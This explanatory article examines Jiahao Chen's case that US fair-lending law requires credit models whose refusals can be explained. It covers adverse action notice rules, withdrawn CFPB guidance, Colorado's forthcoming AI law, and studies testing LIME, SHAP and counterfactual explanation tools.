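# Jiahao Chen on explainability requirements in fair lending and credit models

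## What US law requires when a lender says no

Jiahao Chen, a machine-learning researcher who has worked at Capital One and JPMorgan Chase, argued in a 2018 position paper that US lending law requires lenders to use credit models whose decisions they can explain. His argument starts from lenders' legal duties to tell rejected applicants why they were refused and not to discriminate in choosing whom to refuse.

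Lenders commonly leave much of that choice to a statistical model. The model turns facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments, into a score, and the lender refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. The traditional model is a scorecard, which gives points for each fact and adds them up, so anyone with the scorecard can see where an applicant lost points. Machine-learning models can combine the same facts in far more complex ways, and even their builders may struggle to explain why an applicant scored below the cut-off.

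Chen ran into this problem at Capital One. In 2017 Chen left MIT, where Chen had co-founded and led a research group working on the programming language Julia, and joined the bank expecting to build neural networks. The first models Chen put into production there used logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results, and naive Bayes, which treats each fact as a separate piece of evidence. Both were decades old, and Chen had taught such methods at MIT. According to SCAI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023), a short biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, it felt like a "bait and switch". The reason was banking regulation. The bank needed models whose behaviour people could understand, and before using a model it had to show that the model did not discriminate. This is a practitioner's condensed recollection, and neither of the two lending statutes described below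 lists the kinds of model a bank may use.

Chen later started a responsible machine-learning group at Capital One, then worked at JPMorgan Chase from 2019 to 2021 as a director of AI research, developing techniques for fair-lending review. Chen next worked at the audit start-up Parity and a consultancy, Responsible AI LLC. In January 2024 Chen became New York City's director of artificial intelligence and machine learning, hired to carry out the city's AI Action Plan, according to City & State's *The Adams administration quietly hired its first AI czar. Who is he?*

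### Two statutes, two notices

The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added other grounds, including race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. A characteristic that lenders may not discriminate on is called a protected class.

Regulation B is the federal rule implementing ECOA. The Federal Reserve oversaw it until July 2011, when a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took over. The CFPB republished the rule in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

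Lawyers divide discrimination into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected class, as when a lender asks women for a guarantor but not men with the same finances. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected class from a policy that is neutral on its face, such as a minimum loan size that shuts out far more Black applicants than white ones. Disparate impact can be unlawful even without intent, but Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that federal agencies have stopped enforcing such claims. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit challenging the CFPB's cuts to Regulation B's discrimination rules.

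ECOA also requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses the credit an applicant asked for and makes no counteroffer, closes an account, or changes its terms for the worse. This requirement applies regardless of where the lender got its information. According to Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, the notice must state the action, the lender's name and address, the Act's ban on discrimination and the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also give either the principal reasons for the decision or instructions for obtaining them. A lender has 30 days to respond once an application is complete.

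The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs credit reports, the files that credit bureaus keep on people's borrowing, and gives people a right to dispute errors in them. Its notice duty applies to insurers, employers and landlords as well as lenders, but it depends on where the information came from. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant because of their record of paying rent. If the record came from a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If the landlord supplied it directly, the lender must disclose the nature of the information when the applicant asks. If the applicant provided the rent receipts, FCRA requires no notice. ECOA requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal in all three cases.

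A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five when the number of recent credit enquiries is among them. Listing these factors does not satisfy ECOA's requirement to give reasons for the lender's decision, because they explain only the bureau's score. Lenders may combine the two notices in one letter, and usually do so by ECOA's deadline because FCRA sets none. Dankworth and colleagues observe that courts examine the statement of reasons much more closely than the disclosure of sources.

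### How specific the reasons must be

Under paragraph 9(b)(2) of Regulation B, a lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. More detailed rules are in the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. Reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". There is no required number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that refused someone based on a score may cite only factors that the scoring system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason.

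Many lenders combine credit scoring with human judgement, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the application passed the scorecard but a loan officer turned it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score fell in a grey band and the officer then refused the application, they must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

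A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The factor's link to creditworthiness need not be clear to the applicant either, and the official example is "age of automobile". An applicant may therefore have little idea of what to change. However, the lender may only name factors that drove the decision, and this is the requirement that complex models make harder to meet.

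For scorecards, the official interpretation describes two accepted ways of finding the principal reasons. Both subtract the applicant's points on each factor from the average for that factor. One uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons.

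In an invented example, an applicant scores 10 points for credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), 20 for length of credit history and 30 for income.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 10 | 40 | 30 | 26 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
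| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 33 | 3 |

The shortfalls against applicants who just passed are 30, 15 and 2. The lender would give credit utilisation and length of credit history as its reasons, and would hardly mention income. Against all applicants, the same two factors rank highest, but in the opposite order. Regulation B allows either answer, so even with a simple scorecard, the main reason for a refusal depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

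Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either of those two methods, a phrase the official interpretation does not define. Both methods also require separate points for each factor, which a scorecard assigns by construction. If the effect of income in a model depends on debt, age of accounts and a dozen other factors, income has no points of its own to subtract from.

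### The CFPB on complex algorithms

In *Innovation spotlight*, a 2020 blog post on machine learning and adverse action notices, the CFPB noted that the two scorecard methods date from 1982. The post was friendly to new models. AI might let lenders assess some of the about 26 million American adults who had no credit record and the further 19 million whose records were too thin for a widely used scoring model. The agency stressed that the existing rule was flexible, above all because a lender need not say how or why a factor mattered. It also admitted that it was unsure how the 1982 methods applied to AI models, how accurate explanation methods were for deep learning, and how to put such reasons into words that consumers could follow. It invited lenders to experiment, and two of its programmes offered legal protection for doing so.

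Two years later, the CFPB's tone had changed. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that a lender using complex algorithms for credit decisions cannot excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. A second circular, in September 2023, covered the sample forms that many lenders use as a checklist. In its announcement, the CFPB (2023) explained that a lender breaks the law if it picks the nearest item on the form and that item does not reflect the actual reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of particular spending habits, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The agency's director, Rohit Chopra, added that there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence".

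The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The blog post remains in the agency's archive, under a banner that marks it as incomplete and refers readers to the now-withdrawn 2022 circular.

The CFPB explained its withdrawal of the two circulars in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on firms, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. It complained that much past guidance strayed from the statutes, but it did not say that either circular was wrong, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

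The law underlying the circulars has not changed. ECOA still entitles refused applicants to reasons, and in August 2026 the CFPB's website still carried the official interpretation with all the comments described above. None of those comments makes an exception for complex models. They require a lender to describe accurately the factors it scored, and the 2022 circular's main point, that a lender that cannot identify those factors cannot comply, follows almost directly. The 2023 position on "purchasing history" is easier to dispute, because the official interpretation accepts a phrase as brief as "length of residence", so a lender could now argue that naming the factor is enough.

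The CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcement against firms that depart from withdrawn guidance, and noted that other federal and state regulators have overlapping powers. Consumers can also sue, and the National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers, published advice on using the withdrawn documents in litigation (NCLC 2025). The documents' reasoning may still persuade a judge, though no court has to follow it.

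### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027 under a law that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law applies when an automated system's output materially influences an important decision about a person, including decisions about lending.

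A lender must tell consumers beforehand that it uses such a system, which it can do with a prominent public notice on its application page. If the decision goes against the applicant, the lender has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the system's role in it, and to tell the applicant how to find out what kinds of personal data the system used and where they came from. Applicants may ask for the data and have factual errors corrected, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that this right does not cover the model's scores and predictions.

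It is less certain whether a federal notice can also satisfy Colorado law. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* treats a lender that sends the notices ECOA and FCRA require as having met Colorado's disclosure rules for the same decision. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) reads the law as also requiring the federal notice to include Colorado's information about the automated system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as first introduced, supports the stricter view, since it counted a federal notice only if the notice also satisfied Colorado's requirements. A careful lender will include Colorado's information in the federal notice. The lawyers at Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor also asked whether Colorado would require notices where federal law does not, for instance after an applicant accepts a counteroffer.

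Refused applicants may also request a human review, so far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output, and may not simply defer to it. This comes closer than the notices do to requiring that someone inside the bank be able to explain the model. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), by 2 December the state had adopted rules on when a company may decline such a request, and those rules extend the law to loan servicing and debt collection.

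Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The office has indicated that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to be ready by 1 January.

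## Chen's 2018 case for explainable credit models

Chen argued for explainable credit models in a four-page paper, *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (2018), written while Chen worked at Capital One. Chen argues from the law and banking practice, without reporting an experiment, then proposes four hypotheses about what makes an explanation satisfying. According to a disclaimer, Chen is not a lawyer and does not necessarily speak for the bank.

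Chen wrote the paper for a workshop on recommender systems, the software that picks which films or products to show each user. Credit is relevant to the workshop because banks market cards by using credit-bureau data to list people who qualify, then writing to them. Under FCRA, each letter is a firm offer of credit, which Chen says the recipient need only accept. Choosing whom to write to is therefore close to choosing whom to lend to, and Chen concludes that lenders must be able to check a recommender system used for this purpose for discrimination, as they check a credit model. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit fits this case less well, because people left off the mailing list have not applied and so have not been refused.

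### The legal argument

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons.
2. Those reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal.
3. Where a model decides, the actual reasons lie in how the model treated the applicant's data.
4. So any model that decides credit must be able to supply them.

Chen states the first and last steps. The second comes from the official interpretation that Chen cites, but Chen's summary includes only the requirement that the reasons be specific. The argument fails without the second step, because a lender could use any model and have a clerk write specific, plausible reasons afterwards.

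Chen's legal summary also never names Regulation B. It refers to the rule only by citing the official staff interpretation that the Federal Reserve (2014) attached to Part 202, its own version of the rule. The CFPB's replacement, Part 1002, also numbers the paragraph on reasons 9(b)(2), so citing the older version doesn't weaken the argument.

Chen also writes that ECOA and FCRA require a notice when a lender refuses credit "based on information in a credit report". Only FCRA has that condition. The correction helps Chen's argument, because Chen's wording would let a lender avoid the duty by building its model on bank statements that applicants supply themselves, whereas ECOA would still require a notice.

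The conclusion might mean that people must be able to understand the model itself, which would rule out most neural networks. Or it might mean only that the lender must be able to get accurate reasons by some means, perhaps from a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been built. The law supports the second, weaker reading, since the CFPB's official interpretation does not require a particular kind of model or a single method of selecting the reasons.

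Chen's text mostly supports the weaker reading, though the phrase "explainable models" in the title suggests the stronger one. Chen writes that the law requires "credit decisions to be explainable" and that AI systems must "be able to provide the explanations necessary for adverse action". Chen then asks whether complex models can be explained case by case, which an author who thought the law banned such models would have had no reason to ask. Chen answers that recent work suggests they can be, with fairly short explanations.

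Even the weaker requirement is hard to meet. The lender has to know that its reasons are accurate, and it is unclear what it could check them against if nobody understands the model. If understanding the model were the only reliable check, a lender would in practice have to meet the stronger requirement in order to meet the weaker one.

### Finding errors

Chen's practical argument is that lenders need to "debug" their decisions, as programmers trace a wrong output back to its cause. Chen is mostly concerned with faults in the data, and cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study which found that 5% of consumers had errors on their credit reports that could lead to worse loan terms. Chen adds that data problems correlate with race, so correcting them is also a matter of fairness. As an example, Chen notes that Latinos are more likely than white or African-American people to have no credit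 history. An explanation can show that this history is missing, but unlike an incorrect record, it can't be corrected without new data.

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because of a missed payment by someone else with the same name. If the notice cites delinquent debts, the applicant can spot the mistake and dispute it under FCRA, but if it cites income, they will look in the wrong place. A simple model would not have prevented the mistake, since a scorecard given the wrong record will compute the wrong score. A specific, true reason does help the applicant, so for applicants this argument leads to the same requirement as the legal one.

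Lenders' own staff may find a model more useful if they can understand it. Chen suggests they could quickly find features likely to anger customers, before anyone had complained.

### Two applicants and 294,012 coefficients

In a companion blog post, Capital One's *Advancing Greater Fairness and Explainability for AI Across the Banking Industry*, Chen asked whether a court would accept that the bank gave a card to applicant A but not to applicant B because of "the 294,012 coefficients that differed between their inputs". The wording is loose, since a model normally applies the same coefficients to everyone and only the applicants' data differ. But the question shows why the reasoning behind a scorecard does not carry over to complex models.

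With a scorecard, if applicant A scores 80 and applicant B scores 40, the lender can list the points B lost on each fact, and the losses add up to the 40-point gap. In a model with hundreds of thousands of coefficients, the gap may be made up of so many tiny differences that no four of them account for much of it. The losses may also be impossible to separate, even with only two facts. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60.

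| Credit utilisation | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 80 (applicant A) |
| High | Long | 75 |
| Low | Short | 75 |
| High | Short | 40 (applicant B) |

Starting from A, high utilisation lowers the score by 5 points, and a short history then lowers it by another 35. If the short history is added first, it lowers the score by 5 and high utilisation lowers it by 35. Nothing in the model shows which order is right. The lender could split the 40 points equally, but that rule would come from the lender, not the model. The two scorecard methods in the official interpretation therefore have no fixed points for each factor to compare.

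Systems that keep learning are even harder to explain. Chen mentions reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour based on the results of earlier decisions. A lender may then refuse an applicant partly because of what happened with previous ones.

### Chen's four hypotheses

Chen proposed studying how to generate explanations "rated favorably by human subjects". Researchers have since run experiments relevant to all four hypotheses, but few of those experiments concern loans.

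Chen's first hypothesis is that different audiences need different explanations. Chen argues that only a data scientist who knows the business well has a reasonable chance of understanding the full definition of a concept like creditworthiness, and that executives, regulators and customers need versions in their own vocabulary. Chen predicts that if experts and the public rate the same explanation, their satisfaction will be at most moderately correlated.

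*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) builds on this idea with a software toolkit that includes a credit demonstration for three kinds of user. One of them, a loan officer, sees how past customers with similar profiles repaid. The demonstration does not test whether the users' needs differ.

The experimental evidence is indirect. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports separate studies, neither about lending, in which experts and lay people answered the same questionnaire. Lay people who saw explanations gave slightly higher ratings for understanding causes than those who saw none, whose ratings were similar to the experts'. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Zöller and colleagues with 36 people of varied expertise. Machine-learning experts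 wanted to inspect the system's intermediate steps, while the others preferred a simplified stand-in for the whole model. On credit, *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports a questionnaire and interviews about a hypothetical European lender, but only experts took part. No study appears to have correlated experts' and applicants' ratings of the same loan explanations, so Chen's prediction remains untested.

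The second hypothesis is that directly measurable features make better explanations than composites. An annual salary below a cut-off is easy to understand, but a place in the riskiest 5% according to another model, or a statistical blend of everything in a credit file, is much harder to make sense of. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), an early study of loan refusals, gives this some support. Its participants found specific factors acceptable because they could understand them, including limited credit history, low income and current debt.

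More recent work measures how well people think they understand each feature. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), having 1,440 people each rate three of nine features, including credit score and debt. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether such ratings lead to better explanations. For each of two datasets, one on telecom customers and one on smokers' health, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and understandable. The two models were almost equally accurate.

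Sixty participants chose which of two explanations they understood better, picking the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 telecom pairs and 200 of 300 medical pairs. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable versions scored 1.03 points higher for telecom and 0.08 higher for medical, but neither difference was statistically significant. People seem to recognize the advantage mainly when they can compare explanations, and an applicant who is refused credit receives only one notice.

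Understandable features also differ from directly measurable ones. In the health data, the purely informative set included serum creatinine, which laboratories measure directly but few patients could explain. Many borrowers know roughly what a credit score means, even though it is a composite. Familiarity may matter more than measurability, but the experiment did not separate the two.

### LIME and local approximations

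Chen's third hypothesis is that people will be more satisfied with explanations from a local approximation than with explanations built directly on a complex model. Chen's main example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. As *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) describes it, LIME trains a simple stand-in for the complex model around a single case. For a refused applicant it works like this:

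1. Make thousands of variants of the applicant by changing some of the data, for example lowering the utilisation or lengthening the credit history.
2. Run each variant through the complex model and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, to the recorded scores, so that errors on the closest variants count most.
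5. Present the facts with the largest weights in the simple model as the explanation.

Let f be the complex model, g the simple one, and π(z) the closeness weight of variant z. LIME looks for the g that minimizes the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with a penalty for using many facts.

Applicant B in the table above scored 40. Fixing either the utilisation or the credit history alone would raise the score to 75, so an approximation that counts only the closest variants gives each fact a weight of about 35. These weights are a fair account of B's position, but adding both to B's score predicts 110 for someone with neither problem, whose real score is 80. The approximation is called "local" because it holds near B but fails further away.

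The closest test is a payment fraud study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions with explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The analysts saw 300 transactions per method, and all the explanations had the same format. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also divide a model's score among its features. The versions in this experiment were specific to models that combine many decision trees, like the one being explained, so they are nearer to what Chen meant by explanations built directly on the complex model.

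The analysts liked LIME least. They rated it significantly lower than both other methods on whether the explanations helped them decide faster, though no two methods differed significantly on usefulness. Jesus and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations were too repetitive, since they drew on only 34 of the 111 available features and one feature appeared in almost 90% of them. The result is only weak evidence against Chen's hypothesis, because three experienced analysts are a small sample and very unlike loan applicants. No one appears to have made the comparison in an experiment on loan decisions.

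### Human ratings and statistical measures

The last hypothesis is that human ratings of explanations may differ from statistical measures of their quality. Chen had a precedent in topic modelling, which uses software to sort documents by theme. People's ratings of the topics had correlated negatively with a standard statistical measure.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested this on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the data that would have altered the model's decision. They had 167 people rate 85 explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail, and compared the ratings with seven standard metrics. The models predicted whether mushrooms were edible, how obese people were and whether patients had heart disease. A loan example served only to introduce participants to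 the idea.

Across all the explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the altered case lies to known examples of its new category than to those of any other. The other six had correlations below 0.1 in size. The pattern varied by subject: people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but changes to a more varied set of features for obesity. Combining metrics helped little, and on average even the best type of prediction model did worse than guessing the mean rating every time. With at most 30 explanations per subject, the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within each subject, so weaker ones may exist. This is the best supported of Chen's four hypotheses, but it is also the easiest to confirm because it claims only that two things "may differ".

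### Satisfying and true explanations

All four hypotheses are about how people rate explanations, but ECOA and Regulation B require lenders to give the true reason for a refusal. For example, if the true reason was "age of automobile" and income played no part, "insufficient income" would probably satisfy the applicant better, but citing it would be unlawful.

Experiments suggest that such conflicts can occur. In a pilot study for *LIMEtree* (2020), every participant found LIME's explanations easy or very easy to use, yet they answered more questions correctly with a rival method whose interface they rated poorly. In the fraud experiment, the analysts gave TreeInterpreter the most positive answers but made their least accurate decisions with it (56.5% correct, against 58.6% with LIME and 59.7% with SHAP), though the differences were not statistically significant. Most loan applicants are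 AI novices, and *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of such experiments, reports that novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to "illusory satisfaction".

Studies on loans can have the same problem. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read 32 scenarios in which a bank official gave a customer feedback on a loan application, and chose which of two pieces of feedback was more useful to the customer. They preferred the more elaborate feedback. They could choose without knowing how the bank had reached its decision, so their preference is not evidence that the feedback was accurate.

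A lender that chose its explanation method by customer satisfaction could therefore send false reasons that people like. Tailoring explanations to different audiences, as Chen suggests, carries the same risk. A lender may give its regulator more detail than it gives the applicant, but the principal reasons must be the same. The lender needs a way to check explanations against the model to find the true reasons, and can then use ratings to choose the clearest wording.

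## Whether explanation tools can give the true reasons

By 2021 Chen had become more doubtful about explanation tools. US regulators had recently asked for information on how financial firms use AI, and were showing interest in tools that explain it. That year Chen and Victor Storchan, a colleague at JPMorgan Chase, reviewed the research in a short workshop paper, *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*. They concluded that no tool suits every use, so a firm should match the tool to a stated purpose, audience and application.

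They gave seven grounds for caution:

1. People want explanations for different purposes, such as fixing a model or telling a customer how to qualify, and one tool may not serve them all.
2. The right tool also depends on the type of data and model. A tool made for images may not suit a table of credit data.
3. People trust explanations too readily and read causes into them.
4. Researchers have no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct.
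5. Explanations can be unstable, and can depend on how the model's builders define its inputs.
6. Developers can manipulate explanations so that they mislead.
7. A detailed explanation can reveal a confidential model.

### Reasons for refusal and routes to approval

"The lender refused her because her income was too low" and "the lender would approve her if her income rose" sound alike but are different claims. Chen and Storchan use a similar pair of sentences to distinguish two kinds of tool. Feature-importance methods, including LIME, score how much each fact contributed to the decision, which is evidence for the first kind of claim. Counterfactual explanations make the second kind, describing a change that would reverse the decision.

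Whether a factor was a reason for a refusal is a separate question from whether changing it would reverse the refusal. Suppose an applicant has a low income, heavy debts and several missed payments. Her income may be one of the true reasons for the refusal, yet a pay rise alone would not get her approved. Another applicant has an ordinary income and a recent bankruptcy. Doubling his income might outweigh the bankruptcy, but his income was not why the lender refused him. An adverse action notice must give the reasons for the refusal, so a lender could cite the wrong factor if it wrote its notices with a counterfactual tool, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision.

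In 2021 Chen and several co-authors also published research on producing counterfactual explanations for regression models, which predict a quantity, such as the size of a loss, rather than a category, such as "approve" or "refuse".

*Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, distinguishes explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". The former describe how the model reached its prediction, and the latter describe what makes people default. Explanations true to the data may be more useful for helping applicants become safer borrowers, while those true to the model may be more useful for helping them find errors in their records. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored, so a notice has to be true to the model,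 even if the model is wrong about what causes default.

### How SHAP divides a score

FinRegLab reports that many lenders have come to prefer SHAP to LIME for explaining individual decisions. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, borrows a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts about an applicant, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Each fact's share is its Shapley value. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for fact j:

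φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all facts, and the sum runs over every group S of facts that leaves out j. |S| and |F| are the numbers of facts in S and F. v(S) is the model's average output for people who match the applicant on the facts in S, so the last bracket is the change in that average from also knowing j. The fraction weights each change so that the sum equals the average change over every order in which one could reveal the facts.

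For applicants A and B in the earlier example, a version of SHAP averages the two orders and gives each fact 20 of the 40 points. The shares always add up to the gap, but averaging is only one possible rule for dividing a joint effect.

Chen and Storchan warn that SHAP can give too little weight to facts that overlap. In an invented example, credit utilisation contributes 0.40 to a refusal and recent enquiries contribute 0.30. If utilisation enters the model as two identical columns, whichever column SHAP adds first gets the whole 0.40, because the other adds no information. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so each column gets 0.20, which is less than the figure for recent enquiries.

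| | One utilisation column | Two identical columns |
|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Recent enquiries | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Top reason | Credit utilisation | Recent enquiries |

The applicant, the data and the refusal are the same, but the notice now leads with a different reason. The lender can fix this by adding the two columns together before ranking the factors. Near-duplicates are harder because someone has to decide, for example, whether counts of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late are one reason or three. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats balance, credit limit and utilisation as a single block, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

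Even with sensible blocks, the top reason can depend on the comparison group, as it does with a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the shortfall. They then compared the applicant with people who had passed despite payment histories closer to the applicant's. Those people used 27% of their available credit on average, and revolving credit became the top reason.

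### Tests on real credit files

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. The most detailed evidence comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers that JPMorgan Chase partly funded. The study used records from a national credit bureau to build models that predicted credit card default. Two relatively simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each used 44 facts about an applicant. Two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), used all 652 available facts.

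The researchers picked 3,000 applicants whose risk of default was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as refused. Five companies supplied explanation tools, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Each tool had to identify four facts that led to each refusal.

One test looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on those four facts. If the facts really drove the refusal, the model should refuse the matches too. A second test shifted the four facts, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The researchers ran both tests on four randomly chosen facts as a benchmark. These are the average results for the two complex models:

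| How the tool chose the four facts | Matches the model would accept | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful contributions | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

On complex models, SHAP found facts that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. How a lender uses SHAP also matters. Two of the tools ranked facts by the size of their contribution, whether it hurt or helped the applicant, and did worse than the four that counted only contributions that hurt the applicant.

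The tools often gave different reasons for the same decision, as Chen and Storchan had reported from published studies and their bank's internal research. On the complex models, two tools that used SHAP in the better way shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of the differences were matters of detail, such as one tool naming card balances and another total balances. After the researchers sorted the facts into 14 broad categories, the SHAP tools shared about 2.3 of their four reasons. A refused applicant could still get a noticeably different notice if the lender changed its software.

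Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the XGBoost model, the companies proposed an average of 62 changes per applicant, which would have got only 36% of applicants approved. One company's tool got 98% approved, but with an average of 235 changes. For the logistic regression, an average of eight changes was enough to get 80% approved. The proposed changes also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. With XGBoost, 37% of applicants had no fact on both lists. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, since nobody can erase a past default within a year, but it confirms that a list of true reasons is a poor guide to getting approved.

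The researchers had no list of true reasons to compare with the tools' answers, so they could show only that some tools did better than others and better than chance. The bureau also made them withhold the names of some facts from the companies, so the study could not test how lenders turn a model's inputs into the wording of a notice.

### Tests of correctness that disagree

Chen and Storchan identified the lack of an agreed test as one of the biggest obstacles to using these tools. The usual measure is fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. They objected that fidelity is usually measured over every possible input, including combinations that no real applicant has. Blattner and colleagues' matching test avoids this problem by using real people, but their two tests did not always favour the same tool. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better at matching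 (the model would accept 9% of its matches, against 18% for LIME). LIME did better on the other test, where shifting the facts it named reduced predicted risk by 12 points, against 7 for SHAP.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts do not come only from noisy data. Three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even when the tester can run the model as often as needed. An invented credit model illustrates two of these tests. It adds 4 points of risk for a bankruptcy, a repossession or both, and 1 point for many recent enquiries, so an applicant with all three has 5 points. One explanation names the bankruptcy and another names the enquiries.

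- The sufficiency test keeps only the named fact and makes the rest of the file harmless. The bankruptcy alone preserves 4 of the 5 points and the enquiries alone preserve 1, so naming the bankruptcy is better.
- The comprehensiveness test removes only the named fact. Without the bankruptcy, the repossession keeps the score at 5. Without the enquiries, it falls to 4, so naming the enquiries is better.

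Neither test contains a mistake. They treat "the reason" as meaning different things, and a lender has to decide which meaning fits a notice.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, which uses a form of Shapley value that compares the applicant with one approved profile. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 points of risk only when they occur together.

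| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and enquiries. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail for the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a repossession, since correcting either one alone changes nothing.

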